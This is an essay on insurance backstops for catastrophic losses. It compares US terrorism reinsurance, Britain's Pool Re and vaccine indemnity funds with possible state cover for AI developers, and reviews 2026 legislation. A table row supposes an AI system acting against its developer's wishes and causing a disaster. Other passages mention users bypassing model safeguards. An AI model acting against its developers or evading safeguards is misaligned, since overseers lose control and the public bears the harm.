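Britain faced a similar shortage ten years earlier. In April 1992 the Irish Republican Army exploded a large bomb in London's financial district, and reinsurers announced that they would stop covering terrorism in Britain. In 1993 insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer owned by the insurers that use it.

Member insurers collect terrorism premiums from their customers and pay Pool Re for reinsurance. After an attack, each member pays its own losses up to a fixed amount, and Pool Re pays the rest from the fund it has built up. If the fund runs out, the Treasury lends Pool Re whatever it needs, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. Pool Re pays the Treasury an annual fee for this guarantee. From 2015 the fee was about half of Pool Re's premium income.

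Pool Re has paid more than £600 million for 17 attacks, including the 1993 Bishopsgate bombing in London and the 1996 Manchester bombing, and has never had to borrow from the Treasury. The American scheme has never paid anything, so Pool Re is much better evidence that a backstop can work after an attack, though none of the British attacks cost close to $50 billion.

American insurers pay no fee for their backstop. Excluding captives, they earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025 and have had no certified losses. A fee of 10% of those premiums would have raised more than $6 billion for the government. Insurers would probably have passed the fee on to American businesses by charging somewhat more for cover.

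The timing of payment also affects who pays. Pool Re's premiums come from people who buy terrorism cover. For most of its history, Pool Re charged more for property in central London than in the countryside, and it has offered a small discount to businesses that assess their security. The American government would recoup money after an attack by charging everyone with a relevant policy, whatever precautions they had taken.

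### Did private insurers come back?

Congress meant the Act to expire at the end of 2005, after giving insurers time to learn how to price terrorism risk and raise capital to cover it. Congress has since renewed it four times.

Each renewal up to 2015 moved more of the risk to insurers. The deductible rose from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20%, and the federal share fell from 90% to 80%. Naamane reports that insurers adjusted without much trouble, partly because the changes were gradual and expected. Private reinsurers also offer more terrorism cover than they did in 2002, so in that sense the Act drew private money back.

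However, terrorism reinsurance has grown more slowly than reinsurance for natural disasters. Insurers told the GAO that many of them would cut cover or raise prices if they had to bear a higher deductible or a larger share of losses. The GAO expects that without any federal scheme, some insurers would limit cover or leave certain markets. When Congress has left renewal to the last year, some insurers have issued policies with "springing exclusions", clauses that cancel terrorism cover if the Act expires.

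Insurers have an interest in saying they need free reinsurance, so the springing exclusions are better evidence than their statements. An insurer comfortable with the risk would have no reason to annoy its customers with them. The Act expired for 12 days in January 2015 without a crisis, but this shows little about what a permanent end would do, because almost everyone expected Congress to renew it.

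Insurers have probably taken back the moderate losses but still depend on the government for the largest ones. After more than 20 years, they know little more about the odds of a $50 billion attack, because none has happened. Terrorists also "can and will adapt" to protective measures, as Grande told Hemenway (2026) in *Senate Committee Sends TRIA Reauthorization to the Floor*, so even good data on past attacks would be a poor guide to future ones. AI insurers would face both problems, because models change every few months and some users deliberately look for ways around the models' safeguards.

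### Renewal beyond 2027

The Act expires on December 31, 2027. The House voted 373–15 on June 29, 2026 to extend it through 2034. The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differ on key thresholds, so one chamber has to accept the other's version or both have to compromise (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*).

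The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* says the House bill would mostly continue the present scheme. The smallest loss that the Treasury can certify would rise from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. The Treasury would have to announce within 30 days of an event that it was considering certification, and decide within 90 days after that. Certification has been slow and uncertain, and the Treasury never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The House later loosened the timetable at the Treasury's request, according to APPA, which represents publicly owned electricity companies. A proposed amendment would have shortened the extension to five years and raised the trigger to $250 million.

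According to Newsroom America, the House planned to vote in the week of December 7, 2026 on a bill with the same title as the Senate's. If the House passes the Senate's text unchanged, it will go to the president.

### Insuring victims and insuring those who cause harm

The terrorism scheme mostly protects victims. The owner of a bombed office tower could usually have done little to prevent the attack. Even if a cheap government guarantee makes owners slightly less careful, the chance of an attack changes little, because it depends mainly on the attackers, who neither buy the insurance nor benefit from it.

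An AI developer's liability insurance would pay for harm caused by the developer's own product. The developer decides how to train the model, how long to test it and when to release it, so its care directly affects the chance of an accident. If a backstop led the invented developer to skip its safety measure, society would bear an average of $250 million a year in additional harm.

Protection also works differently for AI accidents, because a developer that prevents its model from making a dangerous mistake doesn't cause a rival's model to make that mistake instead. Misuse by criminals or terrorists is closer to the case of the two towers, because if one model refuses to help, the user may try another. The first developer's safeguards are still worth having, since the other model may be less capable.

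The target of a terrorist attack can also be partly at fault for the harm. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, injured people sued the Port Authority, which owned the building and had ignored warnings that its underground car park was vulnerable. In 2005 a jury assigned the Port Authority 68% of the blame, more than the bombers. New York's highest court later overturned the verdict because the Port Authority was immune as a public agency, a defence that a private owner could not have used. The federal scheme covers liability insurance as well as property insurance, so it could reimburse insurers for claims against a careless owner.

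Airlines were in a similar position after September 11, when victims' families could argue that poor security had let the hijackers on board. Congress capped the airlines' liability at the insurance they already had. It also created a fund that paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead, most of whom gave up the right to sue. Victims received money quickly, but it came from taxpayers, and the cap shielded the airlines from most of the cost of any carelessness. This response is a closer precedent for a catastrophe involving an AI developer than the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act.

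### Which AI losses the Act could cover

The Act does not mention AI, and it applies to an attack carried out with AI as it does to any other. Whether it would pay depends on who acted, why, and what kind of policy covered the harm.

| Event | Would the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Extremists use a model to plan a bombing that damages US buildings | Yes, if the Treasury certifies it. The building owners' insurers could claim |
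| The same group uses a model to make and release a pathogen | The Treasury could certify it, but many policies exclude biological harm, so insurers might have few losses to claim for apart from workers' compensation |
| Criminals use a model to lock hospitals' computers for ransom | Probably not, because they want money and not political change |
| A faulty AI agent shuts down a power grid | No, because nobody was trying to coerce the public or the government |
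| An AI system acts against its developer's wishes and causes a disaster | Probably not, because the Act requires that one or more individuals committed the act |
| A model infringes copyright, defames someone or gives bad medical advice | No |

Naamane gives three reasons why the Treasury may be unable to certify cyberattacks generally, not just those by criminals: they may not be violent or dangerous in the sense of the Act, they often have a financial motive, and the damage may occur on a server abroad. The Treasury confirmed in 2021 that the scheme covers some cyber policies, but there would be no federal help for a large attack that failed any of these tests. The think tank FDD (2026) argues that terrorism is probably a small part of why companies want cyber insurance, and it calls for a separate federal reinsurance scheme. The GAO advises that any such scheme should guard against moral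 hazard, for example by making security measures a condition of help.

If the Treasury certified a bombing planned with an AI model as an act of terrorism, and the victims sued the model's developer, the developer's insurer might be able to claim under the Act, which covers general liability and products liability insurance. The Act does not cover professional liability insurance, which includes most errors and omissions policies, the type Testudo expects developers to rely on. It also does not cover punitive damages, which are Weil's main remedy for AI risks.

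The new exclusions are another obstacle. Insurers must offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as cover for other losses. If a developer's general liability policy excludes all harm arising from generative AI, the insurer can also exclude that harm when it results from a terrorist attack. The government would then have no insured loss to share.

A captive might get around this. The scheme accepts captives, and they earned $17.4 billion of the relevant premiums in 2025. Suppose a developer's captive had earned $10 million in relevant premiums the year before and then owed its parent $1 billion for liability after a certified attack. Its deductible would be only $2 million. It would pay that plus 20% of the rest, about $202 million, and the government would pay the other $798 million or so. A large insurer with the same loss might pay all of it, because its deductible could exceed the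 loss. Warshawsky, a former Treasury official who worked on the first renewal, argues in *Renew the terrorism risk insurance program* for special rules to stop captives from exploiting the scheme in this way.

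## What would a state backstop do to AI developers?

A government that covered AI developers' largest losses would get victims paid but could make the developers less careful. The effect depends on the design, because "backstop" can mean several different arrangements. Under the terrorism scheme, the government reinsures private insurers. A government could instead promise to pay a developer's liabilities itself (an indemnity) or cap by law what the developer owes. It could also run a public insurer that charges each developer according to the risk it creates.

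### Four designs and one accident

Suppose the developer always pays the first $5 billion of its $50 billion accident, and the government has to decide what happens to the other $45 billion.

If the state indemnifies the developer for free, an accident costs the developer only $5 billion, so halving the 1% yearly chance of one saves it an average of $25 million a year. Without a backstop, an accident would cost the developer its whole $20 billion, and halving the chance would save it $100 million a year. A law capping its liability at $5 billion would have the same effect on the developer, but victims would bear the other $45 billion instead of taxpayers.

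If private insurers sell the $45 billion of cover and the state reinsures 80% of it for free, the insurers risk $9 billion of their own. If they price this share accurately, they charge $90 million a year, or $45 million if the developer adopts the safety measure. The measure then saves the developer $70 million in all.

A public insurer that priced in the expected loss on the full $45 billion would charge $450 million a year, or $225 million with the measure. Including the $25 million it saves on its own share, the developer would save $250 million a year, the same amount as society, and would adopt the measure.

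| Design | Who bears the $50 billion | Yearly saving from the measure | Adopts it for $150 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | Developer $20 billion, victims $30 billion | $100 million | No |
| Free state reinsurance of private cover | Developer $5 billion, insurers $9 billion, state $36 billion | $70 million | No |
| Free indemnity | Developer $5 billion, state $45 billion | $25 million | No |
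| Liability capped at $5 billion | Developer $5 billion, victims $45 billion | $25 million | No |
| Public insurer with a risk-priced premium | Developer $5 billion, public insurer $45 billion | $250 million | Yes |

The point at which the state starts to pay matters nearly as much as the price of the cover. If free indemnity started only after the developer had lost its whole $20 billion, the developer would be as careful as with no backstop, and victims would be paid in full. Developers have little reason to lobby for that version, since it would not save them from bankruptcy. Free cover reduces care most among rich developers. A developer with more than $50 billion at stake would adopt the measure without a backstop, but free cover above $5 billion would cut the amount it saves by doing so from $250 million to $25 million.

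A public insurer can charge less than a private one because the government can borrow after an accident instead of having investors keep $45 billion ready. At the 5% return used in earlier examples, keeping that money ready would add $2.25 billion a year to premiums. But if an accident happened early, the premiums collected would fall far short of the losses, so taxpayers would be taking on a risk for which investors demand payment.

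The public insurer also has to estimate the risk reasonably well. If it put the yearly chance of an accident at 0.1%, it would charge $45 million, and the measure would save the developer only $47.5 million in total. The developer adopts the measure only if the insurer puts the chance at about 0.56% or more. The law would also have to make the cover compulsory, because a developer expects to spend $400 million a year if it buys the cover and adopts the measure, and $200 million if it does neither.

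### Swine flu vaccine, 1976

Vaccine makers are probably the closest precedent, because insurers refused to cover them and the US government took over their liability.

In February 1976 a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and President Ford decided to have the whole country vaccinated. Two years earlier a federal appeals court had upheld an award against the drug company Wyeth for not warning a child's parents about the risks of its polio vaccine. Insurers feared that tens of millions of injections would bring many similar suits, whether or not the vaccine caused the illnesses. They refused to cover the programme, and the manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without cover.

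In August Congress required people who believed the vaccine had injured them to claim against the United States instead of the manufacturers. This was close to a free indemnity, but the government could recover money from a manufacturer that had been negligent, so the manufacturers still had a reason to avoid carelessness.

Vaccination started in October and stopped in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By then about 45 million people had been vaccinated, and the vaccine had caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 of them. The expected pandemic never arrived. More than 4,000 people claimed over $3 billion, and by the mid-1980s the government had paid roughly $90 million, or about $2 per person vaccinated.

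The indemnity did get the vaccine made, within weeks of the law. The claims turned out to be small enough for private insurers to have paid, although insurers could not have known that in the summer of 1976. The programme provides little evidence about how an indemnity affects manufacturers' care, because it lasted ten weeks and the government chose the product, timetable and customers.

### The 1986 compensation fund

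Childhood vaccines had the same problem a few years later. Parents sued over brain damage that they blamed on the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Its makers faced nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In 1986 it raised the price to $11.40 a dose and said $8 of that was for liability. Supplies ran so short that the government's advisers told doctors to postpone some children's later doses. Later research found little evidence that the vaccine had caused the brain damage, so a product can become uninsurable because of what courts might decide, even if it is much safer than plaintiffs claim.

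The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund that compensates families without requiring them to show that anybody was careless. Families claim against the government in a special court, which presumes that the vaccine caused an injury if the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination. The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering or for a death. A family that rejects the result can still sue the manufacturer for a badly made batch or an inadequate warning. But in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the Act bars suits claiming that the company should have designed a safer vaccine.

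The fund has paid more than $5 billion since 1988, and suits against the manufacturers fell to a handful a year. Removing the liability stopped manufacturers from leaving the market, but it did not restore their earlier numbers. Lederle stayed and new vaccines reached the market, yet eight of the eleven routine childhood vaccines ran short at some point between 2000 and 2002, mostly because of production problems and because few companies made them.

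A tax on each dose pays for the fund. At first the tax varied with expected injuries, and was $4.56 for a dose of the combined vaccine and 6 cents for a version without the whooping cough part. But the safer whooping cough vaccine introduced in the 1990s carried the same $4.56 tax as the old one, so companies saved no tax by switching. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents.

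It is hard to tell whether manufacturers became less careful, because the Act covered every American maker at once, leaving none for comparison. In the 2011 case, the two dissenting judges argued that it had removed manufacturers' main reason to improve vaccine designs. Designs did improve, with a safer whooping cough vaccine and a polio vaccine that cannot cause polio, but government advisers pushed for both changes. The Act also required doctors to report suspected injuries. In 1999 that reporting system received reports of 15 cases of bowel obstruction in infants given a new rotavirus vaccine, and the maker withdrew the product within months.

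So vaccine makers have less to fear from lawsuits, but a regulator licenses every product and a national system monitors for harm. AI developers have no such licensing or monitoring. The harms also differ. Vaccine injuries are rare, small in total and fairly predictable, and some will happen however careful the maker is. A no-fault fund might suit the many modest injuries that chatbots may cause, but it is a poor model for a catastrophe, since the vaccine fund has paid out only about a tenth of the cost of the hypothetical accident in nearly four decades.

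### Who would set the price?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a public insurer of the kind in the last row of the table. Developers would have to pay the government a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size, and the government would indemnify them against disasters. Trout prefers this to reinsuring private insurers because the government could then influence developers directly.

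The fee is supposed to reflect risk. Under the early nuclear scheme, the government charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it. Trout doubts that an agency could do much better on its own, because developers know more about their models than the agency does. The agency would estimate how much each kind of disaster would cost, but a yearly survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities.

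To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts how the other experts will answer. The main part of an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share of the answers and the average share the experts predicted. If 30% of experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1%, and the experts' average prediction was 20%, that answer scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The opposite answer, which 70% gave and 80% predicted, scores about −0.13.

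This rewards honesty because people tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who privately believes the danger is high will usually expect that view to be more widely shared than the rest of the group does, and so will expect the honest answer to be surprisingly common. The method works without waiting for a disaster to show who was right, but for the same reason it cannot correct experts who are honestly mistaken. For catastrophic AI accidents, honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than dishonesty.

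Developers pay the fee, so they have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee, but a developer could still overstate the danger to raise its rivals' fees. Trout also suggests having independent experts greatly outnumber the developers, which seems more reliable. The plan also includes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for people who report it.

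A more serious weakness is that Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, the amount of computation used in training adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Larger models would be charged more, as larger reactors were under the nuclear fee, but two developers training models of the same size could pay the same whatever precautions they took. Suppose one of four similar developers is considering the $150 million measure, and adopting it would lead the experts to lower their estimate for all four by a quarter as much. The developer would save only about $81 million, so it would decline. It would save $250 million only if the survey asked about each developer's practices.

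Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through a matching scheme called quadratic financing. Developers contribute to the projects they find useful, and the government raises each project's budget to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project gets $4 million and no public money. The formula therefore favours research that helps the whole industry. With so few contributors, it is also easy to cheat. A developer that wants a $4 million project could arrange for three friendly companies to put in part of the money to draw public funds. Trout accepts that the scheme needs defences against this.

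Trout also acknowledges that, however the scheme is designed, a government cannot compensate anyone after an accident that destroys it. For the most extreme risks, the fee therefore works only as a tax on danger.

### A backstop in stages

Two reports from 2026 propose a scheme closer to the nuclear one, in which the state backs up private insurers and an industry pool. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues suggest about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect reports of AI incidents and identify which losses insurers now exclude, because CSIS thinks Congress would otherwise be authorising a backstop "in the dark".

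The exact figures matter a good deal for how much care developers take, though CSIS says they matter less than keeping federal money above industry money. Suppose four developers share the pool equally, the government pays everything above it, and private insurers charge accurately for the first $500 million of losses. With a $20 billion pool, halving the risk at one developer saves the industry about $102 million a year, so the members have no reason to insist on the $150 million measure. They would have a reason only if the pool reached about $29.5 billion. Even then, that developer would save only about $40 million, so the others would have to check that it complied.

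The law also needs to define clearly when the backstop applies. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. That will be difficult because Congress would have to describe failures of models that don't yet exist.

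The main argument for acting early is that a shock could spread. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of output if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped using AI. They cite September 11, when lost output exceeded the direct damage, but they attribute most of that loss to fear. The Congressional Budget Office found that construction continued much as before, which suggests that missing insurance played a modest part.

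The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. That is true only of the government's budget. A free guarantee reduces what a developer has to lose from the day Congress passes it, so it can make an accident more likely in the years before anyone makes a claim.

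The government could attach conditions to its guarantee. Trout and colleagues mention security requirements, openness about risks, and premiums that would pay for programmes to manage disruption caused by AI. They add that the government could share summary scores that private insurers cannot obtain, from classified tests of, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The conditions may be worth more than the premium. If the government made the $150 million measure a condition of the guarantee, developers would have to adopt it even if the indemnity were free.

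### The rescue nobody has promised

Developers may already have an implicit backstop. Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. So charity hazard can arise even without a law that creates a backstop.

A developer rich enough to pay for the whole $50 billion accident would normally adopt the measure. But if it sees a 50% chance that the government would cover everything beyond the first $5 billion, it expects an accident to cost it $27.5 billion instead of $50 billion. The measure then saves it an expected $137.5 million a year, which is less than the measure costs, so the developer declines. Any chance of rescue above 44% would change its decision.

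German savings banks offer some evidence that guarantees encourage risk-taking. Public authorities guaranteed these banks' debts, but in 2001 the European Commission secured an agreement to phase the guarantees out. The economist Reint Gropp and two colleagues found that the banks then took less risk, largely by refusing credit to their riskiest borrowers. An expected rescue is less certain than an explicit guarantee, so its effect is presumably weaker. It could still encourage risk-taking by AI developers, because lenders and suppliers who expect the government to pay them have little reason to charge a reckless developer more.

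A rescue weakens a company's incentive to be careful most when the owners keep their shares. Airline shareholders kept theirs when Congress rescued the industry in 2001, while General Motors' shareholders lost practically everything when the government rescued the company in 2009. If the government needed a failed developer's models to keep running, it could let them pass to a new owner through bankruptcy, as Character.AI's platform is about to, and leave the shareholders with nothing. Developers who expected this would have as much to lose as they would without a backstop. Paying the victims would not rescue the owners either, unless the victims had to give up their right to sue.

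Public statements about a federal backstop conflict. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that the federal government ends up as the insurer of last resort when something becomes big enough. A few weeks later, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for chips, Altman wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout, saying that the country had at least five leading developers and others would replace any that failed.

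### When a few firms dominate

That reason holds only while there are several independent developers. Three providers already account for most deployments. Letting one fail is harder when there are fewer providers, because hospitals or banks that had built their systems on its model could not all move to another in a week.

Concentration also makes an explicit backstop more expensive for the state. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $5 billion accident, and any developer must pay the first $5 billion of its own losses. Expected harm is $500 million a year, and the state pays nothing. If one developer instead serves all the same customers and has a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion accident, expected harm is the same, but the state's expected share is $450 million a year. A fixed retention can therefore be too low for a dominant company even if it seems strict for a medium-sized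 one. Lawmakers could let the retention grow with the company, as the terrorism scheme's deductible grows with an insurer's premiums.

Free cover would probably also encourage the concentration. In this example it is worth $450 million a year to the dominant developer and nothing to the ten smaller ones. Business customers would also have another reason to choose the supplier whose liability the government covers.

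The state could also have to pay claims just as its tax revenue fell. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT launched in 2022. An accident that destroyed confidence in AI would reduce share prices, investment and tax revenue in the same months as the claims arrived. If a single technique for bypassing safeguards caused accidents at two developers, a free indemnity for losses above $5 billion would cost the government $90 billion.

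### What lawmakers had done by December 2026

None of the main laws and bills creates a backstop for AI catastrophes or makes frontier developers buy insurance against them. Most American proposals instead offer protection from lawsuits to companies that pass an outside check. A CSIS report describes several of these proposals and recommends the approach. The report received funding from Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

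| Measure | Status | Effect on liability or insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | Law since June 2026, pilot from July 2027 | A certificate from a licensed verifier counts as evidence in court |
| Ohio, House Bill 628 | In committee in August 2026 | Courts presume that a certified system's owner is not liable |
| California, Senate Bill 813 | Bill | Certification protects a company from some claims |
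| US Congress, Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice-yearly outside audits of the largest developers, and a three-year block on state laws about developing models |
| EU, AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Would have made fault easier to prove |
| EU, revised Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9, 2026 | Strict liability for defective software, with no cap |
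| China, 20 guidelines on technology insurance | Issued in March 2026 | Encourages insurers to cover AI and sets up risk reserves |

Ohio's bill goes furthest towards limiting liability. To overcome the presumption, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had deliberately done wrong, misled its verifier or hidden a risk. Carelessness would not be enough. A developer would therefore do what its certificate required and have little reason to do more. If a certificate gave the hypothetical developer a 90% chance of owing nothing after its accident, adopting the safety measure when the certificate did not require it would save only $10 million a year. If the certificate did require the measure, the two together would cut the developer's expected losses from $200 million to $10 million, and it would adopt the measure. The outcome depends almost entirely on how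 well the verifiers choose their requirements.

Other American bills would increase liability. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI systems under federal law as they would over a defective product. The RISE Act, which Senator Lummis had proposed three months earlier, would reduce liability.

In the EU, the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive means that claims outside the product rules depend on national law. British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so an injured person usually has to prove negligence. Self-driving cars are the main exception. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then seek the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. This pays victims quickly, but it works because British drivers already have to buy insurance.

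In March, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines asking insurers to support AI and other favoured technologies, starting with trials in three regions. Chinese insurers' premiums from technology companies grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole industry. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for copyright, image and reputation claims over AI-generated content. A state that controls an insurer bears part of its losses even without announcing a backstop. The guidelines aim to spread the technology faster, and nothing CSIS reports suggests that premiums will reward safer developers.

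### What Anthropic wants

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), set out five principles for federal law. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that regulation should not weaken people's existing rights to sue and that obeying it should not protect a company from a lawsuit. This puts him against caps on liability and presumptions like the one in Ohio's bill. He also rejects the view that liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

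This position exposes Anthropic to losses because it has a lot of cash that claimants could pursue, although accepting unlimited liability is much easier than paying it. Embedded evaluators might matter more to a backstop than the passage on liability. With an employee's access, they could tell a public insurer which precautions a developer takes, which is the information needed to set Trout's fee.

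Amodei also wants developers to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Trout would make the developer strictly liable and bar claims against anyone else. Under Amodei's rule, a developer that a court found careful would owe nothing after a $50 billion accident, so a state that had promised to pay what the developer owes would pay the victims nothing.
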